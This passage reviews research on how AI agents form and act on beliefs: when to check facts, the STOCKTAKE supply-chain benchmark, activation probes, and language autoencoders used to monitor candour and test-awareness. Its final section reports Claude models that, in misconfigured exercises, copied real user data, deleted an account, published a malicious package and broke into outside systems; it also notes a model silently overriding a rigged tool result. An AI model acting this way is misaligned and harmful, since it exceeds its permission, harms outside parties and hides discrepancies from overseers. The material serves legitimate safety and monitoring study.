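To apply this limit, one needs to know what share of the wrong beliefs are confident. Song and Cai instead report the share of confident beliefs that are wrong, which was 92.4% of the 22,317 beliefs that the agent held with a confidence of at least 0.7. That share can be high even when few of the wrong beliefs are confident. Suppose an agent has 1,000 beliefs and is confident about 100 of them, 92 of which are wrong. If 500 of the other 900 are also wrong, only 92 of the 592 wrong beliefs, or 16%, are confident. The limit then allows the agent to find up to 84% of its errors.

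The 92.4% figure is still a good reason not to rely on this agent's confidence. Its confident beliefs were almost always wrong, while about 60% to 70% of all its beliefs were wrong at the end of the main experiments. If the two sets of records are comparable, confidence was a sign of error. That may not be true of a stronger model, so anyone using stated confidence to direct checks should first measure how it relates to the truth for their model.

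### The price of a check

More accurate beliefs didn't lead to more completed tasks. With the full score, the agent completed 45 of the 220 tool tasks (20.5%). When the score used only criticality and dependency, the agent's table of beliefs was the most accurate, but it completed 35 tasks (15.9%), a drop that could be due to chance. When only uncertainty was removed from the score, it completed 18 (8.2%), a clear drop.

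A rough calculation shows how much checks can reduce an agent's chance of finishing a task. The tool tasks require a chain of nine successful actions. Suppose each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others. With 30 steps, an agent completes the chain in about 57% of runs. If it uses seven of those steps on checks that don't help, the figure drops to about 23%. To make up for the lost steps, the checks would have to raise the success rate per attempt from 30% to about 39%.

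The spatial tasks need only three to five successful actions, so checks add less overhead. On these tasks, the version with only criticality and dependency was more accurate and completed more tasks than the other methods.

However, one of Song and Cai's comparisons raises doubts about whether EnvProbe's checks helped on spatial tasks at all. They compared an agent that made no checks with one that checked the beliefs it was least sure of, and the accuracies were 0.387 and 0.352. The order in the row suggests that the agent without checks scored 0.387, but the column headings suggest that it scored 0.352. Either way, its table was more accurate than that of EnvProbe with its full score, which had an accuracy of 0.341.

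Reading a true value can't make that field less accurate, but the agent may learn less overall if the check replaces a walk into a room. A check reveals only one fact, while an agent that enters a room may see several objects at once. That could explain the result, but an error in the figures is just as plausible. The next row of the same table lists the accuracy of the agent that checks uncertain beliefs as 0.307, not 0.352 or 0.387. In another row, an agent that always knew which beliefs were wrong scored lower than one that had to guess. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the spatial results support choosing checks carefully over making them on a schedule, but they don't support the claim that checking is better than not checking.

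Decision theory offers a simpler rule for when to check. Let p be the probability that a belief is wrong, D the damage from acting on it if it is wrong, and k the cost of a check. If the check is reliable and the agent would act on the answer, it should check when

p × D > k

EnvProbe adds the terms that this rule multiplies. A field that has no effect on the task can therefore still score up to 2 for staleness and uncertainty, which is enough to trigger a check. With multiplication, its score would be zero because D is zero.

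The rule also shows why a fixed budget works badly for some tasks. If a wrong belief would waste five steps and a check takes one, the check is worthwhile when the belief has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the agent is about to delete files that would take the equivalent of 10,000 steps to replace, a check is worthwhile above a 0.01% chance. Gemini CLI's missing folder was such a case. EnvProbe's simulated tasks had no comparable losses, so its results are weak evidence about checks before irreversible actions.

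Estimating p is difficult because an agent's stated confidence can be misleading. A program could instead estimate p from the agent's past checks, by counting how often each type of field was wrong.

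## A supply-chain test with an exact Bayesian observer

Song and Cai graded their agent's beliefs against the truth. This can be unfair to an agent whose evidence was misleading, and too generous to one that guessed correctly. It is better to judge an agent's reasoning against the belief its evidence supported. In the water tank, an observer calculated something like this for a numeric level. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) built a task for language-model agents in which a program can calculate this belief exactly for facts such as whether a canal is closed.

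The agent orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks and tries to keep total cost down. Each week it reads a dashboard, places an order and writes down its reasons. The importer sells about 20 units a week. Sea freight costs about 4 dollars a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs 15 dollars a unit and takes one week. Each unit of unmet demand costs 20 dollars.

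Six hidden factors drive these costs: demand, freight rates, congestion at the port, product quality, the reliability of the cheapest supplier and the state of the Suez Canal. Each factor switches between normal conditions and one or more kinds of trouble, with fixed probabilities. The agent sees only symptoms of these factors, and some of these are misleading. For example, the supplier's scorecard shows a grade that is one step too high.

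### Predict, then correct

A *Bayes filter* keeps a probability for every state that the system could be in. The Kalman filter is the version for numbers with bell-curve noise. For a system with separate states, Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, write the update as two steps:

predicted(s′) = Σ b(s) × T(s → s′), summed over all states s

new b(s′) = predicted(s′) × O(y | s′) / Σ predicted(s) × O(y | s)

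Here b(s) is the current probability of state s, T(s → s′) is the chance of moving from s to s′ in one step, and O(y | s′) is the chance of getting the reading y in state s′. The first step moves the belief forward in time, and the second raises the probability of states that make the new reading likely, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

In STOCKTAKE, the canal can go from calm into a "watch" period. From there, it closes with probability 0.50 and has a false alarm with probability 0.20 each week. The count of passing ships collapses in the first week of a closure, and it collapses in exactly the same way in a false alarm. Suppose the filter puts the probability of a watch period at 0.4, and the ship count then collapses:

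| Canal this week | Predicted | Chance of a collapsed count | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 / 0.28 = 0.71 |
| False alarm | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 / 0.28 = 0.29 |
| Neither | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

The initial probability of the watch period, 0.4, cancels out, so the correct probability of a closure is 0.50/0.70, or about 71%. The following week's count distinguishes a closure from a false alarm, because it stays low in a closure and recovers after a false alarm.

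An agent that is certain of a closure in the first week is therefore overconfident, even if the closure turns out to be real. In a hundred such weeks, it would be wrong roughly 29 times. Its average squared error (the Brier score) would be 0.29, compared with 0.20 for an agent that said 71% each time.

In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote "Disruption confirmed" in the first week of a real closure. It had not bought the 30-dollar briefing that reveals the canal's true state, and without it the evidence supported only a 71% probability of a closure. The agent couldn't calculate that figure because the prompt gave no probabilities. But it had been told that a closure and a false alarm look identical for one week, which was enough to rule out "confirmed".

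Checking isn't always worthwhile when an agent is unsure. With a 29% chance of a false alarm, the briefing pays for itself only if acting on the wrong belief would waste more than about 105 dollars. Sending 40 units around Africa instead of through the canal, as DeepSeek did that week, costs about 80 dollars extra. If that had been its only response, the briefing would have cost more than it was worth.

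### Scoring the agent against the filter

Deb and Krishnan compare each agent with two automatic policies. One is a rule that ignores the symptoms and each week orders enough to bring the stock, including units in transit, up to about 93 units. The other runs a Bayes filter for each factor on the same observations the agent receives. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action from a short list.

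The agent's skill score shows where its cost falls between the two:

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of filter policy)

A *seed* is a number that fixes all the random events in a run. On seed 1, the simple rule cost 9,101 dollars, the filter policy averaged 6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 8,539. Claude's skill was therefore 562/2,169, or 0.26, meaning that it saved about a quarter as much as the filter policy did. A negative score means the agent would have done better to ignore the symptoms and follow the simple rule. Of the 196 scored runs, 33 scored above 1, which is possible because the filter policy isn't perfect and can be unlucky.

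Deb and Krishnan chose 50 seeds that contained plenty of trouble, and four models each played all of them. Each model faced 283 periods of trouble in a hidden factor. Another language model read the agent's reasons each week and listed the factors that the agent described as current problems.

| Model | Disruptions named | Mean delay, in weeks | Mean skill | Seeds cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
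| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models detected problems about equally often, usually in the week the problems began, but their costs differed widely. The two models with the lowest skill were also the quickest to name problems. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting on their beliefs rather than at forming them.

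The detection figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. An agent gets credit for repeating a symptom from the dashboard, such as a failed quality inspection, without working out anything hidden. It also gets credit for naming the right factor even if it gets the type of problem wrong, such as week-long customs checks instead of month-long congestion. The study also reports no false-alarm rate.

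### Correct diagnoses and empty shelves

To measure failures to act, Deb and Krishnan count how often stock ran out in weeks when the agent had correctly named a factor that was in trouble. On seeds with long port congestion and rising demand, this happened in 34% to 43% of such weeks, depending on the model. Across all seeds, the rates were lower:

| Model | Ran out, trouble correctly named | Ran out, trouble not named |
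|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 24% | 12% |

Stock ran out more often when the agent had seen the problem than when it had missed it. Deb and Krishnan attribute this to severity, since the worst weeks are the easiest to notice and the most likely to cause shortages. Timing also matters, because even air freight takes a week to arrive, so an agent that spots a problem can do almost nothing about that week's stock. A correct diagnosis therefore doesn't guarantee enough stock, but we can't tell from the stockout rate how many shortages a better decision would have prevented.

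In the seed 1 run, Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed the port congestion in week 16. In week 22 it had no stock left, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were in transit and due in weeks 23 to 25. Those units were delayed by the congestion and all arrived in week 25. Deb and Krishnan count this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis. But Claude also seems to have held a false belief about when the units would arrive, possibly based on the dashboard's estimated dates. The grader recorded only which factors the agent described as current problems, so it could not detect a mistake about arrival dates.

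DeepSeek made the opposite mistake after the canal closure. It froze its freight rate for four weeks, flew units in and ordered 80 more on top of the 117 in transit, enough together for about ten weeks of normal demand. The closure lasted two weeks, and the run ended with a skill of −1.45.

GPT-5.4 rarely used some of the available remedies. In 63% of the seeds with serious quality problems, it mentioned the problems but never paid for an inspection. Skipping the inspection was the right choice for a batch of 20 units at the test's prices, although Deb and Krishnan treat it as under-reaction. An inspection costs 40 dollars and rescues about 70% of the defective units. At the worst defect rate, 6%, a batch of 20 contains 1.2 defective units on average, so an inspection rescues 0.84 units. Each rescued unit saves 15 dollars in rework and at most 20 in lost sales, so the inspection saves at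 most about 29 dollars.

### Right facts, wrong action

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) test the gap between belief and action more directly. They took 19,663 moments from agents' tasks and asked 18 systems what the agent should do next at each one and what the facts were, such as whether the last action had worked. Most of the systems picked from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came with correct answers to every factual question.

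That share is high partly because these systems seldom get a fact wrong. The most accurate, GPT-6.1, answered all the factual questions correctly in 94% of cases. It chose a wrong action in 10.5% of those cases, but did so about three times as often (30%) when it had got at least one fact wrong.

The tested facts might not have been enough to determine the right action, so Li and colleagues generated situations in which they provably were. Some models could read every fact from the log and could choose perfectly when given only the facts, but their accuracy dropped by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to do both at once. A short program that chose the action from the models' own factual answers was right at least 96% of the time, so in these cases the models had the information but failed to use it. On ordinary tasks, giving a model the correct facts helped much less, because it often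 lacked the next sub-goal.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar gap in repeated two-player games. They used activation probes to estimate three open models' beliefs about an opponent's strategy. The best response to those estimated beliefs would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

Their probes were also more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five tests. This supports Deb and Krishnan's description of stated belief as a lower bound on what a model tracks. An agent may allow for a congested port without mentioning it, so the true detection rate could be higher than 84% to 88%. But stated belief is not a lower bound on what the model uses, because an agent can copy "berth wait: 16 days" into its reasons and then ignore the wait when it orders.

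### From a grade to a residual

Deb and Krishnan had an exact filter but didn't compare the agents' beliefs with its probabilities. They graded whether each statement named a factor, and checked that against the truth. In the first week of a canal closure, calling the closure "confirmed" counts as a correct detection. "Probably a closure, but it could be a false alarm" is closer to what the filter would give, but a grader told to accept only problems that the agent asserts might mark it as a miss.

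A comparison with the filter would need probabilities from the agent every week. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, collected probabilities like these in a chess variant in which either player can secretly change which of their pieces is royal, meaning the one that must be captured. On each turn, the model gave its move and its probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece it had rated more than 50% likely to be royal, that piece was royal in 1 of 62 cases. This is partly because pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be royal, but a model that took this into account would have given lower probabilities.

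The filter would also have to receive exactly the evidence that the agent had, including any briefings it bought. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, call this a passive oracle. The model chooses which experiments to run, and the oracle updates its own probabilities on the results. They measure the gap between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(s) × ln(p(s) / q(s))

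where p is the oracle's probability for each state and q is the model's. It is zero when the two agree. With the oracle at 71% for a closed canal, an agent that says 80% has a divergence of 0.02 and one that says 99% has 0.72. An agent that says 100% has an infinite divergence, because it has ruled out something that the evidence allows. Filbry and colleagues avoid this by treating any probability below one in a million as one in a million.

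The water tank's residual was slightly different because it compared a reading with its prediction. To get the equivalent here, a program would ask the agent for the probability of each possible reading before showing it the dashboard. The agent's *surprise* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the reading it saw. If the agent gave a collapse in ship traffic 1% and the filter gave it 28%, their surprises are 4.6 and 1.3. The useful measure is the agent's excess over the filter, here 3.3, because even a perfect observer can't avoid some surprise. One week's excess is weak evidence, but a CUSUM could add up the excess over many weeks. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses a related measure, comparing a model's predictions with the true probabilities of the next symbol in an artificial sequence.

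Such a residual would show how well an agent uses its evidence, which can differ from how close the agent's belief is to the truth. For example, in a false alarm, an agent that reports 71% matches the filter exactly but favors the wrong answer.

Language models have done badly on comparisons like these, though much of the evidence comes from older models. In *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), open models had to estimate how often a biased coin lands on heads. The smaller models updated their estimates too little, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found that Llama-3.1-70B changed its beliefs about poker hands by three to six times too much, and that the changes had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence. Filbry and colleagues found that models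 generally break Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning. However, modern reasoning models matched the exact answer on problems with a simple formula, and came close on harder ones when they could run code.

This matters for STOCKTAKE because its agents might have calculated good probabilities if they had known the numbers. The filter policy uses the true probability of every change, such as the 85% chance that port congestion lasts another week, while the agents had only a description in words. Some of the gap in skill may therefore come from the agents not knowing how long disruptions usually last, which is a problem with their beliefs rather than their actions.

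Another option is to run the filter outside the model and show the model the result. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tried this on a standard puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so it is better to listen again. After two sounds from the same side, the probability that the other door is safe rises to 97%, and opening it is worth about 6.7 points on average.

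When given the exact probabilities, GPT-4o opened the safe door in 95% of 40 games. When it kept its own written description of its belief instead, it opened a door immediately in every game and chose the safe one in 80%, the same as with no record of its belief. On a larger task about attacking a computer network, the differences in score could have been due to chance.

### Why exact filters are rare

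A Bayes filter needs a list of all possible states, the chance of moving from each state to another, and the chance of each reading in each state. Deb and Krishnan have these because they wrote the simulator. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, points out that a working agent draws on emails, documents, web pages and tool outputs, which are usually infeasible to model with explicit probabilities. For example, nobody has figures for the chance that a test server goes live in a given week, or that an outdated document still calls it a test server afterwards.

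The number of states is another obstacle. STOCKTAKE's six factors have 24 conditions in total, which can combine in 3,840 ways, and there are more states once the filter counts how long each condition has lasted. Because the factors don't influence one another and each has its own symptoms, six small filters give the same answer as one large one. But facts in a software project depend on one another. Thirty yes-or-no facts have about a billion combinations, and Boyen and Koller show that even a few links between facts soon make all of them depend on each other.

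They also show that an approximate filter can be good enough. If the system changes randomly, each prediction step shrinks the gap between the approximate belief and the exact one by at least a fixed proportion, so errors don't build up. The proportion is zero for a fact that never changes, such as which of two folders holds the only copy of a file, so an error about it persists until an observation corrects it.

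The agent's actions also have no effect on the hidden factors in STOCKTAKE. For example, ordering more units doesn't reopen the canal. This makes comparisons fair, because every agent faces the same events on a given seed, but a filter can also work when actions do change the hidden state. In the tiger puzzle, opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door again, and the filter handles this by using different transition probabilities for each action. For a coding agent, someone would have to specify these probabilities for every command the agent might run.

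An exact calculation on an incomplete list of states can still be badly wrong. Dixon gives the example of an economic model with a single state for high inflation, which can't distinguish a boom from stagnation with rising prices. Similarly, a filter whose list left out the junction that Cross described could never have assigned it any probability.

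## Reading beliefs from a model's activations

STOCKTAKE's grader could judge only the beliefs that the agents wrote down. In the water tank, the stored estimate is the same number that runs the pump, so an engineer can read the belief directly. But a language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word it processes, and none of them is labelled "the canal is closed". Researchers have to recover the belief from the activations with a second program, which can introduce errors.

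A simple activation probe reads one yes-or-no fact, such as whether a model holds a key in the grid world that Okcu and colleagues used. But an agent has many beliefs about its environment, each about a particular object. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) showed how to read such beliefs, for example that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist. Later researchers extended probing from short passages to games, tool use and whole agent runs.

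### Reading a word and tying it to a person

Feng and colleagues used Tulu-2-13b, an open model based on Llama 2. Each passage described two people by their country, occupation and favourite food. At each layer, the model represents a word as 5,120 numbers.

To identify countries from activations, the researchers averaged the activations for each country and subtracted the average over all countries, which gave each country a direction u. For a new activation z, the probe computes each country's score, u · z, by multiplying the matching numbers in u and z and adding the products. It outputs the country with the highest score, or no country if every score is below a threshold.

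Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average activation was (3, 1) for Peru and (1, 3) for Laos. Subtracting the overall average, (2, 2), gives a direction of (1, −1) for Peru and (−1, 1) for Laos. An activation of (4, 1) scores 3 for Peru and −3 for Laos, so with a threshold of 1 the probe reports Peru. An activation of (2, 2) scores zero for both, so the probe reports no country.

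This finds the countries in a passage but not who lives in which. To match people to countries, Feng and colleagues used an earlier finding that activations also have a *binding* component, which is similar for words that belong together. In "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy", it is similar for "Greg" and "Peru", and for "Laura" and "Italy". They located it by calculating how the model's answers respond to small joint changes in the activations of a name and an attribute. A space of 50 dimensions, out of 5,120, was enough to capture it. The program assigns each attribute to the name that matches it most closely in that space.

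The model itself seems to use this component. When the researchers swapped it between two names and changed nothing else, the model answered questions as if the two people had swapped countries.

### When the answer is wrong but the activations are right

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They compared the probes with asking the model directly. The table shows how often each method got all six facts in a passage right:

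| Passage | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 97% |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% |
| Spanish | 40% | 26% |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite" | 7% | 98% |
| Short stories, after the same instruction | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish, with a model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% | 9% |

The probes are less accurate than the model's own answers in ordinary conditions, though on the stories they typically got just one fact wrong or missed one. But the instruction to answer the opposite hardly affected them. Even with the sabotaged model, the overlap between the decoded facts and the true ones (the number of facts in both lists divided by the number in either) was 0.68, compared with zero for the model's answers.

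A model that gives opposite answers because it was told to is only following instructions, so its 7% isn't evidence of a false belief. The result does show that an instruction can change a model's answers while the facts remain readable in its activations.

In another test, passages stated the gender of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. Both the model's answers and the probes were biased towards the stereotype, the probes less so. Some of the bias therefore affected how the model represented the passage, and reading the activations can't remove an error already in them.

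The method needs a fixed list of possible values, between 14 and 60 per category. It also did poorly at distinguishing the second person from the third in passages about three people. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that probes like these can't detect a proposition that nobody anticipated. For example, a probe for countries would never reveal that an agent has mistaken a live server for a test copy.

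These passages describe situations that don't change, whereas an agent's surroundings change all the time. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 70B as it read about objects moving in and out of boxes. The activations at the last word did not consistently contain the full state of all the boxes, so a monitor that reads only that position may not recover the full state to compare with the world.

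### Candour and truth

A decoded belief allows two different comparisons. Comparing it with what the agent says tests the agent's *candour*, meaning whether it reports what it has represented. Comparing it with the environment state tests the belief's *truth*. Take an agent working on a server that may be a test copy or live:

| Activations indicate | Agent writes | Server is | Candour check | Truth check |
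|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy | Test copy | Test copy | No alarm | No alarm |
| Live | Test copy | Live | Alarm | No alarm |
| Test copy | Test copy | Live | No alarm | Alarm |
| Test copy | Live | Live | Alarm | Alarm |

The third row describes belief drift in an honest agent. The agent that paid a stranger is an example. Its saved note, its reasoning and presumably its activations all represented the recipient as the friend, so even a perfect probe would only have confirmed that the agent believed what it wrote.

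A monitor can check anywhere whether an agent is saying what it believes, because this requires no outside facts. Checking whether the belief is true does require an outside fact, and a program that has that fact could often just give it to the agent. Reading activations is most useful when the agent has received the right evidence but ignored it or didn't report it. It adds little when the agent believed a wrong value that a tool returned.

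Feng and colleagues compared the decoded facts with the passage, so if a passage says that Greg lives in Peru, "Peru" counts as correct wherever Greg lives. They did not test whether the decoded facts matched the real world or whether an agent was candid.

### Beliefs that models don't act on

Sobotka and colleagues, whose probes usually gave a better estimate of an opponent's strategy than the models' own statements did, also followed these beliefs over time. In one set of games, the opponent was one of two types with known habits. Let b₁ and b₂ be the decoded probabilities of the two types, and π₁(a) and π₂(a) the chances that each type plays action a. After the model sees a, Bayes' rule requires

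change in ln(b₁/b₂) = ln(π₁(a)/π₂(a))

If type 1 plays A 80% of the time and type 2 plays it 40% of the time, seeing A should raise the log-odds of type 1 over type 2 by ln 2, or about 0.69. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the correlation between the actual and required changes across 800 games. By round 10, it had fallen to less than half its initial value. Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size early on, but it responded less and less to new evidence, so its later updates were too small.

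The decoded beliefs were still good enough to play well. An agent that always chose the best response to Llama's decoded belief would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement over Llama's own play. One reason Llama did worse was a bias toward the letter A. It often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when that action was called A, but much less when it was called B. An agent can therefore make a bad move for reasons unrelated to its beliefs.

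Sobotka and colleagues define a model's "belief" as the most accurate information that a linear probe can extract. Because they trained the probes to predict the truth, a probe may pick up traces of correct evidence that the model doesn't use, and indicate a true belief while the model acts on a false one. To test whether the model used the information, they shifted its activations along the probe's direction. In the repeated games, this moved the model's play towards the intended target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a poker game, the result for gpt-oss-20b stayed near chance.

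Researchers also disagree about how much information activations add to what a model says. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that they mostly add none.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied a model's belief about its own need for a tool to answer a question. The researchers had four small open models answer each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. Then they offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model used it. The choice didn't match the need in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B mostly called the calculator when it didn't need to. In 39% of all arithmetic cases, Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator but didn't call it.

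Cheng and colleagues used one probe to decode whether a tool was necessary and another to decode whether the model was about to call one. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular in the late layers at the last word before the answer. For each question, the researchers compared whether a tool was needed, whether the first probe indicated that the model believed it was needed, and whether the model called one. They found that most mismatches were between the decoded belief and the action.

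That finding is weaker than it sounds because the first probe was trained to predict the real need. A good probe therefore agrees with the need by design, and the remaining mismatches must be between the probe and the action. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular.

Cheng and colleagues still reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatches by using the probe to force a tool call when it indicated a need and to block calls otherwise. The mismatch rate fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic problems, but only from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions, perhaps because hard factual questions, unlike long sums, can look easy. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also found that probes on six models could predict whether a tool was needed before the model had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

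### Predicting failure from the first steps

A probe can also predict whether the whole run will fail, without assessing individual beliefs. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) did this so that a program could stop runs likely to fail early on. In TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B after one round. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.59 and rose to 0.90 by the third round. The probe for Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop was near chance at first.

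A probe that predicts failure from an agent's activations may only be detecting hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are hard and fail 90% of the time, while the other half are easy and fail 10% of the time. A probe that separates hard tasks from easy ones, but has no information about how a particular run is going, gets an AUROC of 0.90. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes a fairer test, in which the probe has to rank successful and failed runs of the same task. The probe reads the activations after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, and all runs of a task are in either the training data or the test data.

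Other signals do worse early in a run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that measures of an agent's uncertainty poorly predicted failure midway through long research tasks, where agents often abandon one line of search for another. The measures separated good runs from bad ones mainly near the end, so the paper recommends retrying after a run finishes instead of interrupting it.

Even an accurate failure prediction gives no hint of which belief, if any, is false.

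### Turning activations into text

Finding a belief that nobody thought to look for requires a method that doesn't start from a list of candidate beliefs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic uses on Claude. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and predicts the original activation.

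Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can grade the description directly, as Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains. The training grades the reconstruction instead. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, and the reconstructor learns to rebuild it better. The usual score is

1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

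where errors are average squared distances. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a good part of what the activations contain.

The training doesn't reward statements for being true, and the verbalizer often invents details (*confabulates*). Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check such claims against the text, and found that general themes were right more often than details and that claims repeated across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

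Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that result. They referred to something incorrect or deceptive only when Claude gave its answer. Using a separate method that traces how internal features influence the output, the researchers also found that Claude had calculated the answer in advance.

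The activations suggest that Claude registered a discrepancy it didn't report, which helps in judging its candour. Someone still has to do the sum to find out whether 491 or 492 is right, because the activations can't show that.

The same method can reveal whether a model thinks its situation is real. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, Claude declined and wrote nothing about being tested, but the method produced the description "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe the model's true belief, so they checked whether the readings changed when the belief should. They found fewer signs of suspicion after they made the scenarios more realistic.

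Signs that Claude suspected a test also appeared in 2 of 50 transcripts from real use of Claude Code. Because the work was real, either the autoencoder misread the activations or Claude wrongly suspected a test, but that fact alone doesn't show which.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work, now concentrates more on research likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that models' written reasoning will become a less complete record of their thinking, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor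 than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team has also helped investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems, and in which what the model believed when it acted mattered a great deal.

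## Claude on the real internet: a false belief that survived the evidence

In 2026, four Claude models attacked real computer systems during exercises that Anthropic thought were cut off from the internet. Each exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, a standard test of hacking skill in which the model breaks into a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompt told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the exercises, which an outside partner had built, were misconfigured and left the connection open. The prompt didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

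Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after searching 141,006 test runs. It added a fourth in a longer assessment on 9 September and took back much of what it had first written about the other three.

| Model | What it wrote about the systems it reached | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | They were real but part of the exercise | Copied a real company's user data and, in one run, deleted a user's account |
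| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security firm's database |
| An internal research model | They belonged to a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company's name | Broke into an outside system, then stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's private information |

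The package was on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, for less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to inspect them, which would have limited the damage.

### Real, simulated or permitted

The models had different false beliefs. Opus 4.7's target had nearly the same name as the exercise's fictional company, and the model could reach it from the exercise's network. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked whether the target was a real operating company, Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time.

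To find out which belief led to the attack, Anthropic rewound the transcript, edited it and let the model continue. Without edits, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. With an added registration record showing that the business had existed for years, the figure was 67%. Adding a banner on the company's system that refused access reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions only read data. Adding a note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero. The attack therefore stemmed from a belief about permission. Opus 4.7 correctly believed its target was real, so checking that belief would not have revealed the problem.

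The internal research model's assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it the model reached the public internet. To check whether its surroundings were real, the model ran tests and wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning, then concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Much later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

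In July, Anthropic treated that decision as an encouraging sign, but it may have been luck. In replays from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It backed off every time when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the company was real, and never when Anthropic wrote that the internet was simulated. Statements about reality in this model's reasoning did affect its actions, at least when Anthropic inserted them.

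The model was also willing to give up. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task eight times, but the command didn't work.

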